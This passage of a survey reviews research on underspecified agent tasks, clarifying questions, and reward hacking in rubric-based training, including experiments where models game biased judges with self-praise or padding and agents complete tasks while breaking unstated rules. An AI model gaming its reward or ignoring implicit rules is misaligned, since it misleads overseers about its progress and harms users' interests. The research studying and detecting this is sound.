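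### Task descriptions as incomplete contracts

The second view draws on the economics of contracts. A complete contract would state what each side must do in every situation that could arise. Economists give several reasons why nobody writes one. People can't foresee every situation, and writing down the ones they can would take more time than it is worth. Some terms, such as a promise to work with enthusiasm, are pointless to write because no court could check them. Limited foresight and time leave gaps in the contract's meaning, whereas the difficulty of checking terms is a problem of measurement.

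Paying for the measurable part of a job can make the work worse. A builder paid by the metre of fence will put up a lot of fence and may neglect the gate. When important parts of a job are hard to measure, a flat wage can therefore produce better work than a strong incentive.

In 2018, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who also worked on inverse reward design, and Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, applied this theory to AI by treating a reward function as an incomplete contract between a designer and a machine. Their main argument is that incomplete contracts usually work between people because institutions outside the contract, such as law and culture, supply terms that nobody wrote down.

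If a farmer hires someone to build an animal pen and the contract doesn't mention that a neighbour's well stands in the way, the builder still won't knock the well down. A court would probably find that the contract implied reasonable care for other people's property, and the neighbours would stop hiring anyone who didn't take such care. The builder knows this in advance and can ask the farmer if in doubt.

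A builder with an incomplete contract can work out what law and culture would add to it, but a machine that maximises a written reward has only that reward to go on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can fill in incomplete instructions as the builder does.

The two views have a lot in common, since a model that has learned customs from text already has some of the builder's knowledge, but they differ over the rest. An agent can find some missing facts in its surroundings and learn general norms in training, but other facts, such as a user's budget, may be known only to the user. In those cases, an agent with common sense can at best recognize that it should ask. Researchers can study how often this happens by removing details from a description and checking whether agents recover them.

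### Removing details from tasks that agents can do

Pu, Lee and colleagues published such a test in *LHAW* (February 2026). They mostly chose tasks that agents could already complete, or at least get halfway through, so that later failures would point to the missing information. The tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which involves repairing real code; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software company.

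A language model first split each task description into separate pieces of information and sorted them into four kinds:

| Kind | What the agent lacks without it | Example of a request with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary" (for whom, and how long?) |
| Constraint | Limits, thresholds or methods | "List top customers" (by what measure?) |
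| Input | Which file, data or system to use | "Use the latest dataset" (stored where?) |
| Context | Background needed to interpret the request | "Send the report to the team" (which team?) |

The model also estimated how badly the task would fail without each piece (its criticality) and how easily an agent could guess it (its guessability), giving each a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. These scores set the priority for removal:

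$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A vital file name has a priority of 1 if nobody could guess it, and 0.5 if an agent might guess it from the folder. The researchers then deleted one or two pieces from each description.

A model's opinion that a detail matters doesn't prove that it does. Pu and colleagues therefore had agents attempt each shortened task several times and classified the gap by what happened:

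- A gap is critical if every attempt fails.
- It is divergent if some attempts succeed but the attempts end in different results.
- It is benign if every attempt reaches the same successful result, which shows that agents can fill it in.

They also discarded descriptions that now described a different task. If "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "Find me all users", an agent that returns everyone has completed the task as described.

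In some runs, the agents could ask a simulated user questions. This user was a language model that had the original description and answered only questions about the deleted details. The table shows the percentage of MCP-Atlas tasks that agents completed in at least one of three attempts, first without and then with the chance to ask questions.

| Model | Full description | One detail removed | One removed, could ask | Two details removed | Two removed, could ask |
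|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 60.5 | 73.7 | 38.7 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 50.0 | 71.1 | 43.5 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 44.7 | 68.4 | 40.3 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 44.7 | 76.3 | 35.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 52.6 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 66.1 |

Without being able to ask questions, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 23 of 38 tasks with one detail missing and 24 of 62 with two. When it could ask, it succeeded on five more tasks in the first group and 26 more in the second, gains of 13.2 and 41.9 percentage points. It therefore did slightly better with two details missing than with one (81 against 74 percent). Two missing details may be easier to notice than one, but a difference this small could also be due to chance.

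These drops are probably much larger than the effect of leaving a detail out of an ordinary request. Pu and colleagues chose half of the 100 MCP-Atlas tasks because agents had always failed without the deleted information. The results still show that some details matter a great deal and that strong models of the time often couldn't supply them.

Other results support the view that models can infer missing details from context. When the missing detail was background context, Opus still succeeded on 92 percent of MCP-Atlas tasks, and asking questions didn't raise this rate. When a goal, constraint or input was missing, it succeeded on only 37 to 42 percent. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the existing code offers many clues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79 percent of the shortened tasks, and being able to ask questions didn't improve its results.

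The Sonnet result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model asked a question in only 11 percent of attempts. GPT-5.2 asked one in 81 percent of attempts on the same tasks and improved from 69 to 91 percent. The simulated user evidently had useful information that Sonnet seldom requested.

### Finishing the job but breaking the rules

An agent can also finish a task in a way the user would have forbidden. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) therefore scored completion and compliance with the rules separately, and counted an attempt as a success only if it passed both checks.

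They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks. One was complete, and the others made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. "Context" here includes the inputs that Pu and colleagues treat as a separate kind. Five models attempted every version three times with each of four harnesses (the software that supplies a model's context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. These are the average percentages:

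| Version | Completed | Followed the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Constraints missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but they cut compliance by 73.0 points. Missing constraints are harder for a user to notice because the agent still finishes the work, whereas an unclear goal usually leaves it unfinished. The finished product may look fine to anyone who doesn't check how the agent made it.

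Completion fell partly because nobody in the experiment answered the agents' questions, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask counted as not finishing. To estimate the effect of answering, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average on the full description. This raised the success rate from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when constraints were missing. The gains imply that agents asked questions in roughly a third of the runs with no goal and about one in 20 of the runs with missing constraints. An agent can easily tell that it doesn't know what to produce, but it has little reason to ask about a constraint it doesn't know exists.

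Huang and colleagues scored agents by the same rules on all seven versions, including rules they had deleted from the text. Agents almost always followed the rules when the description stated them, so the 4.7 percent mostly reflects what the description left out. Every model and harness also had a success rate of zero in that condition, so the score can't be used to distinguish a careful agent from a careless one. Pu and colleagues might have discarded some of these descriptions as new tasks, as they did with "Find me all users".

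The ambiguous versions have a similar problem. In one scheduling task, the description prohibits using clearly secret material but presents the profile tools as resources for submitting the work. An agent that uses a profile tool is arguably following the description, even if the complete version would have prohibited doing so.

The argument from incomplete contracts supports scoring at least some unstated rules. A new bookkeeper who finds a colleague's password doesn't need to be told in writing not to use it, and the colleague would object to its use even if nobody had forbidden it. A reasonable test is whether a sensible person with the same text and tools would have inferred the rule. Researchers could apply it by giving people the shortened tasks and scoring agents only on the rules that most of them followed. The current compliance figures are good evidence of what happens when users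 omit rules, but weak evidence about the agents' judgement.

### What people leave out of research questions

Both benchmarks rely on details that researchers removed or blurred. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what people themselves leave out when they use deep research agents, which search the literature and write long reports with citations. Three junior researchers used one of these agents for two weeks, and Wen and colleagues collected 203 cases in which a participant reworded a question after reading the answer.

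In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first lacked. In 45 percent of these cases, the first question left out the scope, such as a period, place or population. In 37 percent it lacked precise terminology, and in 33 percent it left out preferences about the answer, such as which criteria to compare. Some first questions lacked more than one of these kinds of information.

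Three people are a small sample. These omissions also differ from the deleted details in LHAW, because the person may not have had some of the information when they first asked. For example, someone who learns the right technical term from the first report couldn't have supplied it beforehand, even if asked.

The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks, for example by replacing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers". They scored three agents' reports against what the original questions required. Removing scope or terminology lowered scores substantially in most comparisons, while removing preferences had a smaller effect.

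The agents' citations remained about as accurate as before. A reader could therefore check every source in the report and find no errors, even though the report answered a broader question than the one they meant to ask. The agents also took their search terms less from the user's question and used more words that appeared in neither the question nor the documents they had found. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents were filling gaps with assumptions from their training.

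Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the missing information. When they did, they usually stated an assumption and continued without asking. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed nothing. This doesn't show that stating assumptions lowers quality, since agents may notice only the more serious gaps. A stated assumption also lets the reader see where the report went wrong.

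### Training models to ask useful questions

If agents rarely ask questions, developers can train them to ask, but they need a training signal for the questions. For software repairs, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) looked for qualities of a good question that a judge model could score directly. Rewarding the agent for fixing the bug after hearing the answers would require a full repair attempt for every set of questions.

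Researchers removed different kinds of detail from bug reports to see which omissions affected an agent's success. Error messages and other evidence of the failure seemed to matter most, followed by details of how to implement the fix, although the estimates were too uncertain to rank them firmly. The researchers also compared questions that the full bug report could answer with those it couldn't. Users can usually respond to "Share the stack trace" (the list of steps that led to a crash), but few could answer "What is the middleware execution order?"

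They used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that asks questions before another model attempts the repair. Its reward is the average of four scores:

- how few of its questions the bug report already answers
- how little its questions repeat one another or reuse a template
- how many of them the user could answer
- how important the requested information is for the repair

A set of questions that fails one check gets no marks for later checks. Without this rule, a model could earn marks for "answerable" questions by asking for facts already in the report.

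On 250 shortened bug reports, the repair agent had these success rates:

| Source of questions | Success | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI's lead over GPT-5 is only three bug reports, so the main result is that it did about as well while asking 41 percent fewer questions. Training CLARITI without the reward for answerable questions lowered success to 24.4 percent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. That probably isn't the full explanation, because GPT-5 Nano's questions scored about the same for answerability as this weakened model's but led to 29.6 percent success.

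In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) separate deciding whether to ask from choosing what to ask. In one of their examples, a user asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table with figures for 2018 and 2019. A model that was only prompted to clarify asked for "more context", got the same question back and gave a wrong total. The model trained with their method, CIGAsk, asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019 and answered correctly.

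To teach the model when to ask, CIGAsk adds 0.3 to the reward for asking about an ambiguous request. It subtracts 0.3 for failing to ask about one, and also for asking about a clear one. To teach the model how to ask, it measures how much the user's reply $u$ helps a fixed copy of the model to predict the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(y \mid \text{conversation with } u) - \log P(y \mid \text{conversation without } u)$$

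If the user's reply to a question raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 80 percent, the gain is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If the user only repeats the request, the probability barely changes and the gain is close to zero. Li and colleagues multiply the gain by 0.3 and add the result to the reward.

On a set of financial questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 87.3 percent of ambiguous requests and 26.0 percent of clear ones. Without the reward for asking at the right time, it did so on only 17.1 percent of ambiguous requests. Clear requests make up about 84 percent of the dataset, so at the first two rates, roughly three in five of the conversations in which the model asked a question would not have needed one.

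These methods need training examples for which someone already knows what information is missing. CIGAsk uses the correct answer and an ambiguity label, while CLARITI's training compares its questions with a complete bug report. A request like "build a beautiful waterfall" has no complete version to compare against. The simulated users also reply patiently and have full information, whereas a real user may be busy or may not know the answer.

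### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking the user more questions eventually brings less benefit. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) examined agents that turn vague requests into database queries. The agents tended to stop asking questions too early, and making them ask more improved their results. But when the researchers set a target of ten questions, an average of only 4.8 addressed a real ambiguity. Another 2.9 were about unimportant details, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

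Decision theory offers a rule for when to stop asking for clarification. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) have an assistant ask only if the expected value of acting after the answer, minus a penalty for the exchange, exceeds the value of acting now. Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the user wants the 2019 figure and a 40 percent chance that they want the 2018 one. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, answering now with the 2019 figure is worth 0.6. If the penalty for a question is 0.1, asking first is worth 0.9, so the assistant should ask.

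The result changes if the user can easily correct a mistake. If needing a correction lowers the value of the answer by 0.2, answering now is worth $0.6 + 0.4 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.92$, which is slightly better than asking. This reasoning applies to a figure in a chat but not to deleting a file without a backup, because a correction can't restore the file.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the rule on simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Their assistant satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The assistant also did about 6 points better than one that always asked. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models generally asked less when given more time to think. They appeared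 to spend the time improving their answer to one interpretation.

How disruptive a question is also depends on the person being asked. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Being able to ask raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. It therefore kept about two-thirds of the benefit with fewer than half the questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) allows for such differences by subtracting the user's effort from the task reward, using a weight that each user could set. It may be worth asking a shopper for their size, but not for a price that is on the product page.

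An agent can search for the answer before interrupting anyone. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models how the value of searching declines with each failure. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the answer is in the user's records, and each search has a 50 percent chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 25 percent chance of success. After one failure, the chance for the next search drops to about 17 percent, and after two, to 10 percent, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. At some point, asking becomes better than searching again.

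Wang and colleagues also consider one person who supervises several agents. An agent with other work may benefit from asking early, since it can keep working while it waits. But its question might delay another agent that can't proceed without help, so the agents can't decide well when to ask by looking only at their own tasks. In simulations, a method that accounts for these delays reduced total costs by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules for when to ask.

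All these calculations apply only to an agent that already suspects something is missing. In AM-Bench, agents seldom suspected an unstated rule, so better timing of questions would have prevented few of the violations. Someone has to write such rules down, build them into the tools, or train the agent to respect them without being told.

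## Whether the objective still works once a system is trained on it

A judge model can use a written rule as a criterion for scoring attempts at a task. Researchers usually test such a measure by checking whether it ranks ordinary attempts as people would. A measure can pass this test and still fail in training, because training pushes the system toward high scores, whether the attempts are good or the measure has overrated them.

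Suppose a judge scores 99 percent of a model's answers correctly but wrongly gives its highest scores to the other 1 percent, which are bad. Only about 2 percent of random pairs include one of these bad answers, so the judge ranks almost every pair correctly. But if the model writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, that answer has a 63 percent chance of being bad. With 1,000 answers, a bad pick is almost certain. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem by making high-scoring answers more common in the next round.

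### When raising a proxy can make things worse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a proxy and the true reward hackable if a system could have two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

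where $J$ is the expected total reward. Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. The proxy still omits the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth no more than either of the rooms it counts.

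This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time. It scores 0.4 on the proxy and is worth 1.4 to the owner. Another policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, so it scores 0.5 on both measures. The second policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner would much prefer the first.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a system can adopt any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Considering only policies with nearly the best proxy score doesn't help.

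The paper acknowledges that its definition is strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find the worse policy. So almost any proxy could be hacked, but the theorem doesn't establish how often this happens. The paper cites an earlier study that built flawed proxies on purpose and found reward hacking in five of nine settings.

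### Quality that rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage grows as optimisation continues. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead and called its scores "gold". They had it label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of them as proxies. They then optimised answers against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

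One way to optimise is to write $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. For this method, the average gold score closely followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, which preference training also uses to measure distance, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero, and its value there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For example, if $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gold score would peak at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. At $d = 5$, the whole gain would be gone.

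Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning also produced a rise and fall, which fit a slightly different formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second formula also fits methods that learn from comparisons without training a separate reward model.

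One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, one proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Of 100, it scored an answer about a tornado highest. The tornado answer had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 compared with 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 compared with 0.48). The gold model also makes mistakes. It scored an answer about potholes at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

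Random errors in a proxy can't easily explain why quality falls. If the errors follow a bell curve and vary as much as quality does, half of every gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but doesn't fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped improving them.

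More human judgements delay the fall, but only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well. It implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent, because $\log M$ doubles. It also means that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising sooner.

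### Training on a judge's mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same problem in rubric training. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers. A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

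Every 25 training steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medicine / science) | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
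| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% / 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited only about 10 percent of all medical criteria. Late in training, nearly two-thirds of the newly credited weight was for criteria that the panel judged unmet. The judge's average accuracy on ordinary answers was therefore a poor predictor of how much of the model's apparent progress would be false. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine.

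On HealthBench, a separate check that uses physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4 to 29.3 percent by step 200, then fell to 27.7 percent by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.6 percent.

The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

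In a separate test, the panel's members agreed with medical and scientific experts about as closely as GPT-OSS-120B did, so when the panel rejects something that GPT-OSS-120B accepted, the panel may be the one in error. Some of the 15 to 21 percent may therefore be legitimate progress. The researchers consider their figures a lower bound because they count a criterion only if all three panel members reject it.

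### When the judge is right but the rubric is incomplete

A model can exploit a rubric through the judge's mistakes, which a better judge would avoid. For example, one medical criterion in the study requires the answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A judge that credits an answer saying only that plasma volume rises has made a mistake. A model can also exploit a rubric when the judge makes no mistakes.

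*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a gap in a rubric. The task is to name the capital of France, and the rubric requires only that the answer name Paris. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks. The judge has applied the rubric correctly, so a better judge wouldn't help.

To look for such gaps, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained medical model with the one trained using the strong judge. When the three panel models used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8 percent of prompts. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4 percent. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

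| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90 percent of their weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and less than 9 percent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or padded. During training, the average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

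On HealthBench questions, the same trained model's overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41. The experiments didn't include a model trained on rubrics with more penalties, so it isn't certain that the imbalance caused the decline.

Both sets of judges are language models, and no people compared the answers. The judges without rubrics were told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers. Different instructions might have produced a figure well below 78.4 percent. The result is strong evidence that the rubrics left out qualities emphasised in these instructions, but weaker evidence about which answers patients or doctors would prefer.

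### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, a judge may have several biases, and nobody knows exactly what they are. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built CHERRL, a test environment in which they plant a known bias. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. A second judge adds 0.5 to the reward if it finds a particular feature, such as self-praise. The researchers record the two scores separately, so they can see when the model starts to pursue the bonus instead of the task.

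They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following and health questions with four biases: towards certain words, a certain format, phrases of blessing, and self-praise. In six of the eight combinations, the total reward kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The last column gives each model's score on a benchmark for its own subject:

| Training task | Planted bias | Step at which hacking began | Benchmark score |
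|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Certain format | 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage in both subjects. A developer who checked the training run at step 400 would have seen no sign of it.

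Wang and colleagues suggest that a model discovers a bias sooner if the rewarded feature tends to occur in good answers. Early in the health training, answers with blessings were about as likely to be good as answers without them, so ordinary training didn't discourage blessings. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the rubric score discouraged it at first. The pattern fits all three biases within each subject, but six runs are too few to establish a rule.

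A general test may also miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, where another model compares the answers, the self-praising instruction model scored 10.5, while the model trained without a planted bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect the comparing model favored some of the same habits the training had encouraged.

A planted bonus is more consistent than most real biases, so the step numbers may not apply to ordinary training. But the models trained without a bonus improved, so the experiment shows that a fault in the judge was enough to make a model worse at its task.

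### How much the remedies help

**Stronger judges.** Using GPT-OSS-120B instead of GPT-4o-mini as the judge substantially reduced the credit given for unmet criteria. It also reduced the fall in overall quality, as rated without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Both trained models still scored below the untrained one. Stronger judges also cost more, and training needs a judgement of every answer.

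**Dropping criteria at random.** In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o-mini as the judge but ignored a random part of each rubric at every training step. If a model learns to open every answer with a neat summary, for example, that habit earns nothing on steps that omit the "well organised" criterion. The judge scores all answers to the same request on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

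A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the models on separate benchmarks every 20 steps. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, with the late average covering steps 400 to 600:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

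Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science, but barely changed the peaks. In science, even the model trained on full rubrics scored about 10 points higher at its peak than the dropout models did late in training. Dropout therefore reduces the harm from training too long, but a developer who can find the peak gains much more by stopping there.

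The number and choice of criteria also matter. In medicine, dropping 60 percent of the criteria brought the late average slightly below that of full rubrics. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated a model's answers lowered it to 27.0, perhaps because this put more pressure on criteria the model was already learning to exploit. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them separately. If two criteria reward the same habit and each separately has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both are missing only a quarter of the time.

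**Repairing rubrics before training.** RubricArmor, developed by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, looks for gaps in a rubric by having a language model write a deliberately flawed answer, like the one that puts Paris in Asia, that still meets every criterion. If another judge confirms the flaw, the system revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks. It repeats this with new answers for up to seven rounds.

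The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for rubrics written directly from the request and 74.0 percent for the best competing method. Describing possible flaws without writing actual flawed answers gave only 71.7 percent. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that adjusted for length or style.

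These results support repairing rubrics, but they are only indirect evidence that the repairs prevent reward hacking. The experiments didn't measure whether quality fell as training continued. The attacks also come before training, so they may miss tricks that the model learns later. Even a repaired rubric can't stop a weak judge from misapplying a good criterion.

**Stopping early.** The training judge's score is a poor guide to when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini runs, it was still at or near its peak when training ended, long after the panel's score had peaked. A KL penalty doesn't determine when to stop either. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping early, and someone still had to choose its strength.

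A stronger judge could check a small sample from time to time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable for occasional tests but not for every training answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

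Wang and colleagues instead gave training logs to an AI agent that compared early and late answers. The agent detected hacking in all six CHERRL runs without seeing the separate rubric scores, and its estimates of when the hacking started were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

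Stopping early also depends on watching the right measure. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge, both the panel's rubric score and the model's internal signal kept improving until near the end of training, so neither gave a reason to stop much earlier. Yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model. To catch a gap in the rubric, a developer needs a check that doesn't use it, such as asking people to compare whole answers.

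## Whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to described ones

A developer could avoid gamed judges and incomplete rubrics by training a model on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, instead of on the described task. The developer would then rely on the model also getting better at work that only people can judge. If this works reliably, it matters much less that nobody can write a reward function for building a village house. Wei's argument that AI will master whatever is easy to check leaves open whether that skill carries over.

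Skill on checkable tasks may carry over to described ones partly because checkable tasks teach habits that are useful elsewhere. A model that learns to repair software practices splitting a job into steps, using tools, noticing mistakes and trying again, and designing websites for clients requires the same habits. The model has also read a great deal about what people consider good work, so it might need only better problem-solving to produce such work.

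Skill on checkable tasks may not carry over to described ones, mainly because training strengthens only what affects the reward. Suppose a model writes a patch, a small change to a program, that passes every test but duplicates existing code and has no documentation. The program's maintainers might well reject it, but it would still earn the full reward if the reward is based on the tests. A model could therefore keep getting better at passing tests without writing more patches that maintainers would accept.

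*New Frontier of AI*, a summary of a talk by Scale AI, which sells training data, casts doubt on whether skill on checkable tasks carries over to described ones. It contrasts rapid gains in mathematics and code with limited progress in research planning and strategic decisions, where checks are weak or slow. The demand for rubrics also suggests that skill carries over only partly. According to Chen and colleagues, verifiable rewards worked well in mathematics and code but exposed a gap in open-ended tasks, which researchers turned to rubrics to fill.

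Skill doesn't always carry over fully even from one checkable field to another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on a combined index of mathematics tests. It scored 164 on the matching index for software, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

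*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of AI on paid work that can't be checked automatically. It contains 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, across 23 categories of work, including architecture, game development and product design. Each project consists of a written brief, the files needed to do the job and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

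An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design.

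In October 2025, the best of six agents succeeded on about six projects, or 2.5 percent of the total. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model released in November 2026, gave its score as 41.3 percent. Scale AI's talk had cited the 2.5 percent figure as evidence that progress was slow outside checkable fields, but that evidence is now out of date.

The increase shows that models have become much better at work that people have to judge, but part of it may come from avoiding errors that a program could have caught. These were the problems that evaluators found in the 2025 agents' work, which could have more than one:

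| Problem | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
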